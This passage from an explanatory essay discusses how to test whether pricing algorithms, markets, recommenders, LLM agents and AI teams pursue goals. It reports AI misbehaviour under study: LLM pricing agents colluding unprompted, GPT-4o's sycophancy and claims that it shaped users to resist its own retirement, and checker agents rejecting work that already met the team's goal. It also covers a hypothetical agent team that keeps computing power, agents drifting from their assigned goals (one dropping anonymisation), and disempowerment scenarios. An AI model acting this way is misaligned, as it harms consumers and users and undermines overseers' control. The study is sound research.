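### Punishment or a fixed reaction?

If the price war is meant to deter undercutting, raising a price shouldn't start one, because that sends customers to the rival firm. But Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars too. Some of the programs they studied settled on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and penalized departures from those outcomes.

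The original experiment contains similar evidence. In a session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, the programs responded to any unfamiliar pair of prices by moving to low prices and then returning to their usual ones. They did this even when both programs had departed from their usual prices, so there was no single cheater to punish.

A simple rule can produce most of this behavior. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studied Q-learning in a simplified market and found that the most successful programs learned a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. With only two prices available, the strategy is to charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one firm cuts its price, the firms' prices differ, so both charge the low price next. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price.

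This rule makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period when both prices are high and 6 when both are low, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 13. A firm that undercuts once earns 3 more in the first period and 4 less in the next. But if we add a third, higher price and apply the same rule, a firm that raises its price also starts a price war.

| Disturbance | Expected if the reaction only deters undercutting | Expected from the simple rule | Reported result |
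|---|---|---|---|
| One firm cuts its price | Price war, then recovery | Price war, then recovery | Price war, then recovery (Calvano and colleagues) |
| One firm raises its price | No price war | Price war, then recovery | Price war (Epivent and Lambin) |
| Both firms move to different unfamiliar prices | No single cheater to punish | Price war, then recovery | Low prices, then recovery (Calvano and colleagues) |

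The results in the last two rows fit the simple rule better. Epivent and Lambin accept that firms in a stable arrangement could respond to every departure in this way, so the results don't rule out punishment. Learning may also have favored the reaction because it made price cuts unprofitable. Deterrence would then be something like the reaction's function, though not necessarily its goal, as with the plankton.

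Researchers still disagree about why the prices are high. Lambin attributes them to two programs learning at the same time and calls the apparent punishment spurious. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a response to a different critique, Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, adds that a program can learn to punish itself after its own price cuts, without responding to its rival. A tester who hid only the rival's price from such a program could wrongly conclude that it wasn't using a reward-and-punishment scheme.

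Calvano and colleagues also gave trained programs new partners and let them continue learning. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The learned reactions evidently lead back to prices that suited one particular partner, not to high prices in general. For two programs that have stopped learning, the best-supported goal is therefore their usual pair of prices. If we include the learning process in the system, profit is a better candidate for the goal.

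A tester could distinguish these goals by changing the simulated customers so that a lower price earns more. Programs that have stopped learning should keep returning to the old prices, while programs that are still learning should eventually stop doing so.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. The test should include forced price rises as well as cuts. Otherwise, investigators could mistake a general reaction to unfamiliar prices for a defense of high ones.

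### Language models and AI traders

Language models can set prices without this long training, because they come already trained on a broad range of text and a firm can direct them with ordinary written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that competing models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which discusses the latest version of their work, notes that rivals may also be able to exploit Q-learning programs.

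The effect of wording suggests that high prices are more likely a means of following an instruction to earn profit than a fixed goal of the models, since a fixed goal should survive a harmless rephrasing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer trace part of the effect to the models' reasoning about price wars. A tester can test this by deleting a remark about price wars from a model's saved notes and rerunning the next period many times. If the prices don't change, the remark probably wasn't influencing them.

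Financial markets add a further difficulty because traders often can't see who did what. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) worked out how traders with private information could collude in a theoretical market, then replaced those traders with learning programs. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

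Fair Observer describes two ways this can happen. In one, an unusual price triggers a spell of trading that punishes whichever program departed from the usual pattern. In the other, the programs share a bias in how they learn, so they all trade too cautiously. The profits may look the same in both cases, but the programs respond to a departure only in the first. A tester could briefly force one program to trade aggressively and see whether the others change how they trade.

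The control that Epivent and Lambin used would be less informative here. A trader that sees only the market price can't distinguish a rival's aggressive order from a large order by an outsider, so it may punish both. The pricing programs saw both firms' prices, which gave them enough information to treat a rise differently from a cut. Before counting a misdirected reaction as evidence against a goal, the tester should check whether the system had enough information to tell the cases apart.

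In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the test, which depends only on whether the other programs respond to the forced trade.

### The programs in the flash crash of 2010

Testers can rarely disturb a real market, but on May 6, 2010, a large seller did so by accident. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 of them, prices had fallen sharply, and hardly any buyers were left. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied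 and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

We know from its design that the selling program's goal was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If a tester reran the event with twice the trading volume, the program should sell about twice as fast. Halving the price while keeping the volume the same should not change its selling rate. The program helped push the price down, but lowering the price was not its goal, and the price was not one of its inputs.

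The goal of the fastest traders is less obvious. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes figures from the official report showing that in about 15 seconds near the bottom of the crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They seem to have been controlling their holdings closely.

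Chance could easily produce the same result. The average trade was about five contracts, so 27,000 contracts is about 5,400 trades. If each trade were equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, the typical imbalance would be 5 × √5,400, or about 370 contracts. Trades between two of these traders also cancel out when we add up the group's holdings.

The same problem affects the finding that the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction. They traded roughly 820,000 contracts on an ordinary day. At that volume, random buying and selling in trades of five contracts would leave them about 2,000 from where they started, so their holdings would usually stay within 4,000 too.

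The rate at which the holdings returned toward zero is better evidence. Slides for *The Flash Crash* report that on the three days before the crash, the fast traders shed 0.6% of their net holdings per second. That gives the group a response time of 1/0.006, or about 167 seconds, although its members can act within milliseconds.

Those three days can't confirm the goal, because the accounts were selected partly for holdings that returned to a low level on those days. The day of the crash is a fairer test. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the statistical relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices didn't change as prices fell. This gives some support to the idea that the traders aimed to keep their holdings small, but none to the idea that they aimed to keep the market price steady.

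### Does a price that rebounds have a goal?

Much shorter crashes are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden jumps and drops in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Two of the paper's examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, so no person could have reacted to these two events while they were happening.

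In both examples the price quickly rebounded, which looks like persistence. Johnson and colleagues think the exchange's automatic safeguards, or programs that exploit such jumps, were probably responsible. But their computer model of a market also produced rebounds without either. Each simulated trader has a few strategies for responding to recent price movements and uses whichever has worked best lately. None has any idea what the right price is. If many traders adopt the same strategy, they all sell at once and the price collapses. When the pattern of prices changes, another popular strategy may make them all buy, and the price rebounds. If few traders share a buying strategy, the price stays down.

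Prices in real markets also don't rebound reliably after mini flash crashes. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 such events from 2007 and 2008, and the 100 trades after each. About 25% had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% ever recovered completely, and about 30% recovered by less than a fifth.

Even these figures may overstate the market's tendency to recover. In 78% of these cases, the event ended when the price first moved the other way, so the first step of a recovery was often part of the definition of an event. To correct for this, a tester could use the same rule to pick out events in randomly generated prices and see how often prices recover after them.

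Braun and colleagues also questioned whether fast programs cause most of these events. In about 60% of them, a single order that a person could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they couldn't reconstruct the fastest exchanges of orders. The programs don't seem to cause the recoveries either. *HFTs and Flash Events* cites an analysis of 65 flash crashes in French shares in 2013, in which high-frequency traders kept selling aggressively and contributed nothing to the rebound.

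The evidence from these very brief events doesn't support the idea that either the market or the programs had a goal of restoring the price. The market as a whole more plausibly had such a goal in the recovery of May 2010, because slower investors could buy when a price fell below what they thought the shares were worth. Their purchases would act as negative feedback, even if each investor wanted only a bargain, and the market would regulate itself much as Daisyworld does.

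A single recovery can't show that the market works this way, and the price might not have recovered without the five-second halt. In a simulated market, a tester could compare how the price responds to a huge sale unrelated to the companies' value and to a real fall in that value. If investors' estimates of value guide the price, it should recover after the sale but stay down after the fall in value. A price that rebounded equally in both cases would be following a mechanical pattern. The tester could then repeat the sale without the automatic halt to find out whether traders can restore the price by themselves.

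### A team of 10,000 agents

Large teams of AI agents raise the same question about parts and wholes. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents worked a total of about 880,000 hours, equal to about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent.

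The assignment explains why the team worked on the proof. To test for a further goal, a tester needs a specific candidate, such as "keep as much computing power as possible". But more computing power also helps with the proof, so if someone shut down 1,000 agents on the second day and the team started 1,000 replacements, either goal would explain the replacements.

The two goals lead to different behavior once the work is done. In a rerun, the tester could give the team a finished, computer-checked proof halfway through. A team directed only at the assignment should check the proof, report it and stop, as Russell's beetle did once it had something to hold. A team also directed at keeping its computing power might start new projects or delay its report. The tester would first have to make sure the instructions didn't ask for further work.

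This test requires a log of the exact instructions given to every agent, including those that agents wrote for one another, because an assignment can change as agents pass it on. The log should also include every message, file change, tool use and request for computing power, with the agent's identity and a time from a shared clock. Without these details, the tester can't tell whether an agent started a side project or was following another agent's instructions.

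The record must also cover what people and other software did. If an engineer restarted the agents that had been shut down, the team of agents didn't replace them itself. For reruns, the tester needs copies of the agents' memories and files, saved at regular intervals, and the version of the model they used. Logging should continue after the proof is complete, when a further goal would be easiest to see.

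Nobody could read the whole log. Suppose the team spent one agent-hour in 10,000 on a side project, or 88 agent-hours in total. A tester would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen agent-hours for a 95% chance of seeing any of the side project. Software would have to search the rest, preferably for actions the tester had specified in advance, such as requests for computing power that the proof did not require.

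One run also provides less evidence than the number of agents suggests. If the agents are copies of the same model and exchange messages, they don't count as 10,000 independent cases. The team as a whole may also respond much more slowly than its members. With a response time of three hours, it could complete only nine recoveries in an 88-hour run.

If the tester finds signs of a further goal, the next step is to find out whether individual agents have it or only the team does. The tester can restart one agent from its saved state and replace the other agents' messages with neutral ones about the proof. If the agent still asks for unnecessary computing power, the tendency doesn't depend on the others' messages. If it stops, the tester can restore those messages a few at a time to find out which of them prompted the requests.

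## The tests applied to slow systems that include AI

A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may need a year to recover from losing its biggest customer. A complete test would then take three years, and neither the company nor its AI would stay the same for that long. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model at the center of one case below, was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days and was removed from the service after 641. Researchers also usually can't disturb such a system on purpose, since nobody will let them take away a company's biggest customer.

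### Substitutes for an experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event disturbs some systems and leaves similar ones alone. Suppose a court makes a video site switch off personalized recommendations in one country. Political videos fall from 20% to 14% of viewing time there, and from 20% to 18% in a neighboring country. Switching off the recommendations then accounts for about 4 of the 6 percentage points, but only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The court may have acted because viewing habits in its country were already unusual, so the tester should check whether habits in the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

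A tester can also compare many similar systems, such as 50 companies of which half use AI for purchasing. If those with AI recover faster when a supplier fails, the AI may be the reason, but well-run companies may both adopt AI sooner and recover faster anyway. The companies' results may also not be independent, because many rent the same AI model. If the results of any two companies have a correlation of 0.2, an average over all 50 is only as precise as an average over about five independent companies (50/(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6).

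Historical records cover decades and are inexpensive to use, but they can make random variation look like recovery. If a company's profit varies at random around $10 million a year, a year below $5 million will usually be followed by a better one, even though nothing acted to restore the profit. Records also leave out failures. If 100 companies lose their main customer, 60 recover and 40 close, a database of companies still in business will show 60 recoveries out of 60.

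Simulation can cover years in minutes, but its results depend on what the designer builds into it. People are the hardest part of the system to speed up. If a site retrains its recommendation system every week and viewers take six months to form new habits, the AI changes about 26 times as fast as the viewers, and a simulation in which both change at the same rate would test a different system.

### Recommendation systems that change their users

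Many recommendation systems learn to predict what people will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for example by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual tastes. An incentive to change users can exist without having any effect, because a system that learns only from immediate results is never rewarded for the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built two very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal it.

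In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best guess for each if the program ignores how its guesses affect later rounds. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Always guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of σ² + 1, where σ² is the variance of the first number and 1 is the variance of the second. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number gives about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. This second strategy therefore has a lower average error whenever σ² is above 0.25, but its benefit comes one round later.

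The other test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has responded to a benefit that its designers meant to hide from it.

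Ordinary training passed both tests. Population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often failed, especially with large populations. Each program still learned only from immediate results. The foresight came from the slower copying process, which favored programs that happened to have set up an easier next round.

But a failure may have causes other than foresight. Q-learning, the method behind the pricing programs described earlier, also failed in three of five runs without copying, and in those runs the program cooperated 80–90% of the time. If a program usually repeats its last move, then when it cooperates, it usually cooperated in the previous round too. Rounds that follow cooperation give higher rewards, so the program attributes to its current move a reward that its previous move earned.

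Krueger and colleagues then moved each program to a different copy of the game after every round, so that any later benefit went to another program. The undesired behavior fell to near-normal levels in most conditions. Moving the programs works like Powers's strip of cardboard, except that it blocks the benefit instead of a signal.

They also simulated a news site. Showing a story to a user increased that user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top stories visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Moving the recommenders between copies of the site didn't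 solve the problem here.

The simulation is good evidence that a training method can make use of changeable users, but not that real readers change in this way, because Krueger and colleagues built that change into the simulation. Their results also held only when the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did, so a tester would have to check whether this is true of a real site.

To test a real recommender, we could find cases where two stories are equally likely to get a click today, but one tends to narrow the reader's interests. A system directed only at today's click should choose each about half the time. If it prefers the narrowing story, we could hand some readers to a different recommender every week and retrain the first one. The preference should then fade if it depends on benefiting later from readers' narrower interests.

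A later case involved a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and went back to an earlier version within days. Tests before the release had missed the problem, and ordinary users had rated the new version well. The case shows that training on ratings can pull a model toward pleasing people. It doesn't show that the model changed its users, and whether it had done so came into dispute when OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o.

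### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. If the reversal was compensation for an outside change, the tester has to ask which system compensated and what it was keeping steady.

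One answer is that the model protected itself through its users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes an OpenAI employee's argument that GPT-4o catered to people so well that it shaped their behavior in ways that resisted its own retirement. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims more broadly that some chatbot personas persuade users to promote the personas' interests, including by creating more such personas.

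GPT-4o may well have caused the attachment that led to the protest. But even if it helped cause its own return, it wasn't necessarily aiming for that, just as a good restaurant doesn't aim for the petition its customers sign when it closes. The model was also absent from ChatGPT during the protest, so it couldn't adjust its behavior to the removal, and evidence of a goal would have to come from earlier conversations. A tester could run simulated chats, telling the model in some that it will soon be retired and in others that a different model will be, and compare how often it urges the user to object.

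The users' own reasons were mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 protest posts. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. 6% described both, so about two-thirds described neither. Many posts objected to losing the right to choose.

Another possible goal was keeping OpenAI's customers. Both goals predict the model's return in August 2025, but they give different predictions for its next retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time and preferred its warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

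People protested again. According to Fortune (2026), some begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model alive. This time the company went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Software developers kept access to some versions for longer, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last of the main text versions for them on January 14, 2027. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, and some now asked OpenAI to release the model's weights so that others could run it.

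After the first removal, GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT in about a day. By early December 2026, nearly 300 days after the second removal, it had not returned. This is strong evidence against the idea that the company and its users together were holding the model's availability steady. The goal of keeping customers fits both episodes better. The episodes even suggest equifinality, or reaching the same goal by different means, because OpenAI first brought back the old model and later made its new models more like it.

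However, the two removals were different disturbances. Users had no warning of the first but two weeks' notice of the second, and by then most of them had moved on. The 0.1% figure also covers all users, while the people who had protested successfully were paying customers, and the company's motives are self-reported. Cancellations would be better evidence. If they rose from 2% to 5% a month among individual subscribers after February 13, and from 1% to 2% among business customers who still had partial access, the removal would explain about 2 percentage points of the increase among individual subscribers, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. If OpenAI reacted to losses of that size whichever model caused them, customers would be the better candidate for the controlled variable.

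GPT-4o's effect on people may not have been unusual. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of a much later model made similar complaints about losing it in November 2026 and called its replacement inferior. If people mourn many models, we can explain the protest without assuming that GPT-4o had any special power. A proper comparison would count complaints per regular user for each model, including models that disappeared without complaint.

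### When every participant is replaceable

In August 2025, a few executives could decide the outcome. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is more worried about processes that no particular person or program controls. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he argues that a process can reliably lead to a result no matter who carries out its steps. One of his examples is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up.

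Critch's main scenario is an economy in which companies hand more and more management to AI because automated companies work faster. A manager who refuses loses business to managers who automate. Eventually the companies trade mostly with one another, and their production uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as clean water. Replacing any one company, manager or AI system changes little, because another takes over its role.

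Such a process would do well on a test of persistence. Suppose automated companies grow 10% a year faster than others, so that the ratio of automated to ordinary business grows as

e^(0.1t)

with t in years. If they start with 1% of the market, they reach half of it after about 46 years. If a government then closes half of the automated companies, their share drops to a third, but it returns to half in about seven years. Nobody in this calculation wants an automated economy. Each company only has to seek profit, or the less profitable ones only have to shrink.

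The tester can distinguish a process directed at automation itself from one that only follows incentives by changing the incentive instead of the participants. If a tax made automated companies grow 10% a year slower than the rest, their share should fall under a process that only follows incentives. A process directed at automation would produce attempts to avoid the tax, such as lobbying against it or moving abroad, even where ordinary management had become more profitable. Critch's argument doesn't require such attempts, because he claims only that the result survives a change of participants. He concludes that people should work on the structure of the process as well as on individual AI systems.

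*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their power to push back when these institutions neglect them, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper adds that the losses could reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on people could use their wealth to influence laws.

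For a tester, this is mainly a prediction that compensation will weaken. When unemployment jumps in a democracy, voters and unions complain, and the government usually responds. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that response should become smaller or later as states depend less on taxes from wages. Countries that live mostly on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because they too depend less on taxing their people. But these countries differ from others in many ways, and a government may also respond slowly because it is poor or badly organized. Weaker compensation would support the worry about lost influence, but it would not show that the economy had acquired a goal of its own.

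It isn't clear that natural selection is a good model for companies either. In the discussion below *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that compares chatbot personas with parasites, one commenter argues that selection still applies to AI, because popular models bring in money that companies use to build similar ones. Another replies that people design companies to make money, and that companies have nothing like a genome to copy with small errors and try to prevent close copies of themselves because copies would be competitors. The two views lead to different predictions, because selection can act only on what already exists, while a designer can change course as soon as the incentive is announced. If companies began to rehire managers before the tax took effect, that would be evidence of planning.

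### Could a company have a goal of its own?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has some motivation about how they should be, and can act on both. A group meets the standard only if it forms reasonably consistent judgments as a group, which majority voting can't guarantee. Suppose three directors agree that their company should expand only if demand will rise and costs will stay low.

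| | Will demand rise? | Will costs stay low? | Should we expand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for expanding, and a majority still votes against expanding. The company can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and letting the decision follow from them. It will then expand, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat a well-organized group as an agent in its own right, since its judgments can't simply be inferred from those of its members.

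A company could therefore meet their conditions, and an AI system that keeps the company's plans consistent might help. A market as a whole probably doesn't, because it has no procedure for reaching a judgment and no way to detect conflicts among its prices. But goal-directedness requires less than agency in this sense, since Daisyworld can regulate temperatures without judging anything.

To test a company, we could look at what happens when information reaches only one part of it. Suppose the sales office learns that a product is unsafe. If the factory soon changes the design, the company as a whole is using the information. If sales staff merely stop mentioning safety while the factory keeps making the same product, the parts may be pursuing their own targets. Teams of AI agents have the same weakness. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that check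 work and reject results that already meet the team's goal, because each gives too much weight to its own job of blocking anything doubtful.

### Single agents on long runs

A tester can run real experiments on a single AI agent, and speeding them up is easier because the simulation needs no lifelike population. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) had an agent manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed it either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 steps of three months each, or seven and a half simulated years, the agent received news and emails that favored the other goal but contained no order to switch.

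The researchers measured goal drift, the tendency to depart from the assigned goal over time, by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. They ran every condition 20 times. With simple instructions, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

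In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit for a while, as a means to lowering emissions later, and then to switch to lowering emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps. Models failed to sell wrong stocks they already held more often than they bought new ones, so a tester who logged only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

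The length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of equal length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its answers with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense answers. The agents apparently tended to continue whatever pattern the record contained, although the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

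That tendency is a problem for the 30-step test because an agent that copies its own earlier moves will keep buying profitable stocks, just as an agent that pursues profit will. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks where copying and pursuing the goal lead to different behavior.

| Test | If the agent pursues its assigned goal | If it copies the record | Result |
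|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure against profit | Stays with profit | Stays with profit | Almost no drift in any newer model |
| Takes over from an agent that has drifted | Returns to profit | Continues to drift | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned consistently; Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further |
| Instructions change from profit to low emissions after 15 steps | Switches | Stays with profit | GPT and Gemini models switched; Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not |

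A perfect score on the first test is therefore little evidence of why the agent keeps pursuing its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did switch in the last test when it reasoned at length before acting. Menon and colleagues also scored the fund's current holdings instead of adding up all past investments, so an agent that lapsed and then corrected itself could return to a score of zero. This measures persistence better, because a running total keeps counting mistakes the agent has already corrected.

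Drift can also reveal a second goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per condition. A standing instruction told the models to favor one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. Told to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but included the check in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the values were reversed. Less reassuringly, Grok Code Fast 1 stopped hiding people's identities when comments praised the usefulness of complete data.

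If equally strong arguments in opposite directions move an agent mostly one way, the agent probably gives weight to something besides its instructions. But it is hard to make two arguments equally strong, and a warning about stolen passwords may be more convincing than a complaint about slow code.

It is also debatable whether every such change is a fault. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift, and distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem. Removing the pressure could help to distinguish them. For example, an agent might include the security check because of a warning in the code that later turns out to be a mistake. If the agent had only adapted, it should then return to its instructions, whereas an agent that had drifted would keep including the check.

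### Scoring the stability of a goal

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects many of the general scores that researchers have proposed, including a scale from 0 to 4 for how well a system holds on to a goal. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 4 keeps robust policies across different situations. The scale is easy to use, but two testers could disagree about what counts as a moderate distraction.

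*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) offers a formula. In each of D sessions, the tester asks the agent to describe its identity and goals, and then measures the distance between one description and the next. The persistence score is roughly

P = 1 − (average distance between neighboring sessions) / (largest distance between any two sessions)

This score can rank agents in the wrong order. If an agent's goal moves steadily in one direction, by one unit per session over 11 sessions, the average distance between neighboring sessions is 1 and the largest distance between any two is 10. The agent scores 0.9, although its goal has ended up far from where it began. An agent that alternates between two nearly identical wordings of the same goal scores 0, because its average and largest distances are equal. With only two sessions, any difference gives a score of about 0.

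More frequent sessions make the problem worse. If the tester questions the drifting agent ten times as often, each change is a tenth as large and the score rises to 0.99. Comparing every session with the first avoids this, and one of the methods Lassiter and Bent describe compares the system's internal state in this way. But an agent's internal state can change a great deal while it works toward the same goal, and its description of the goal may not match what it does. A safer test would give the agent the same choices in every session, in situations where the assigned goal and its most likely alternatives call for different actions, and record how many of the agent's choices have changed since the first session.
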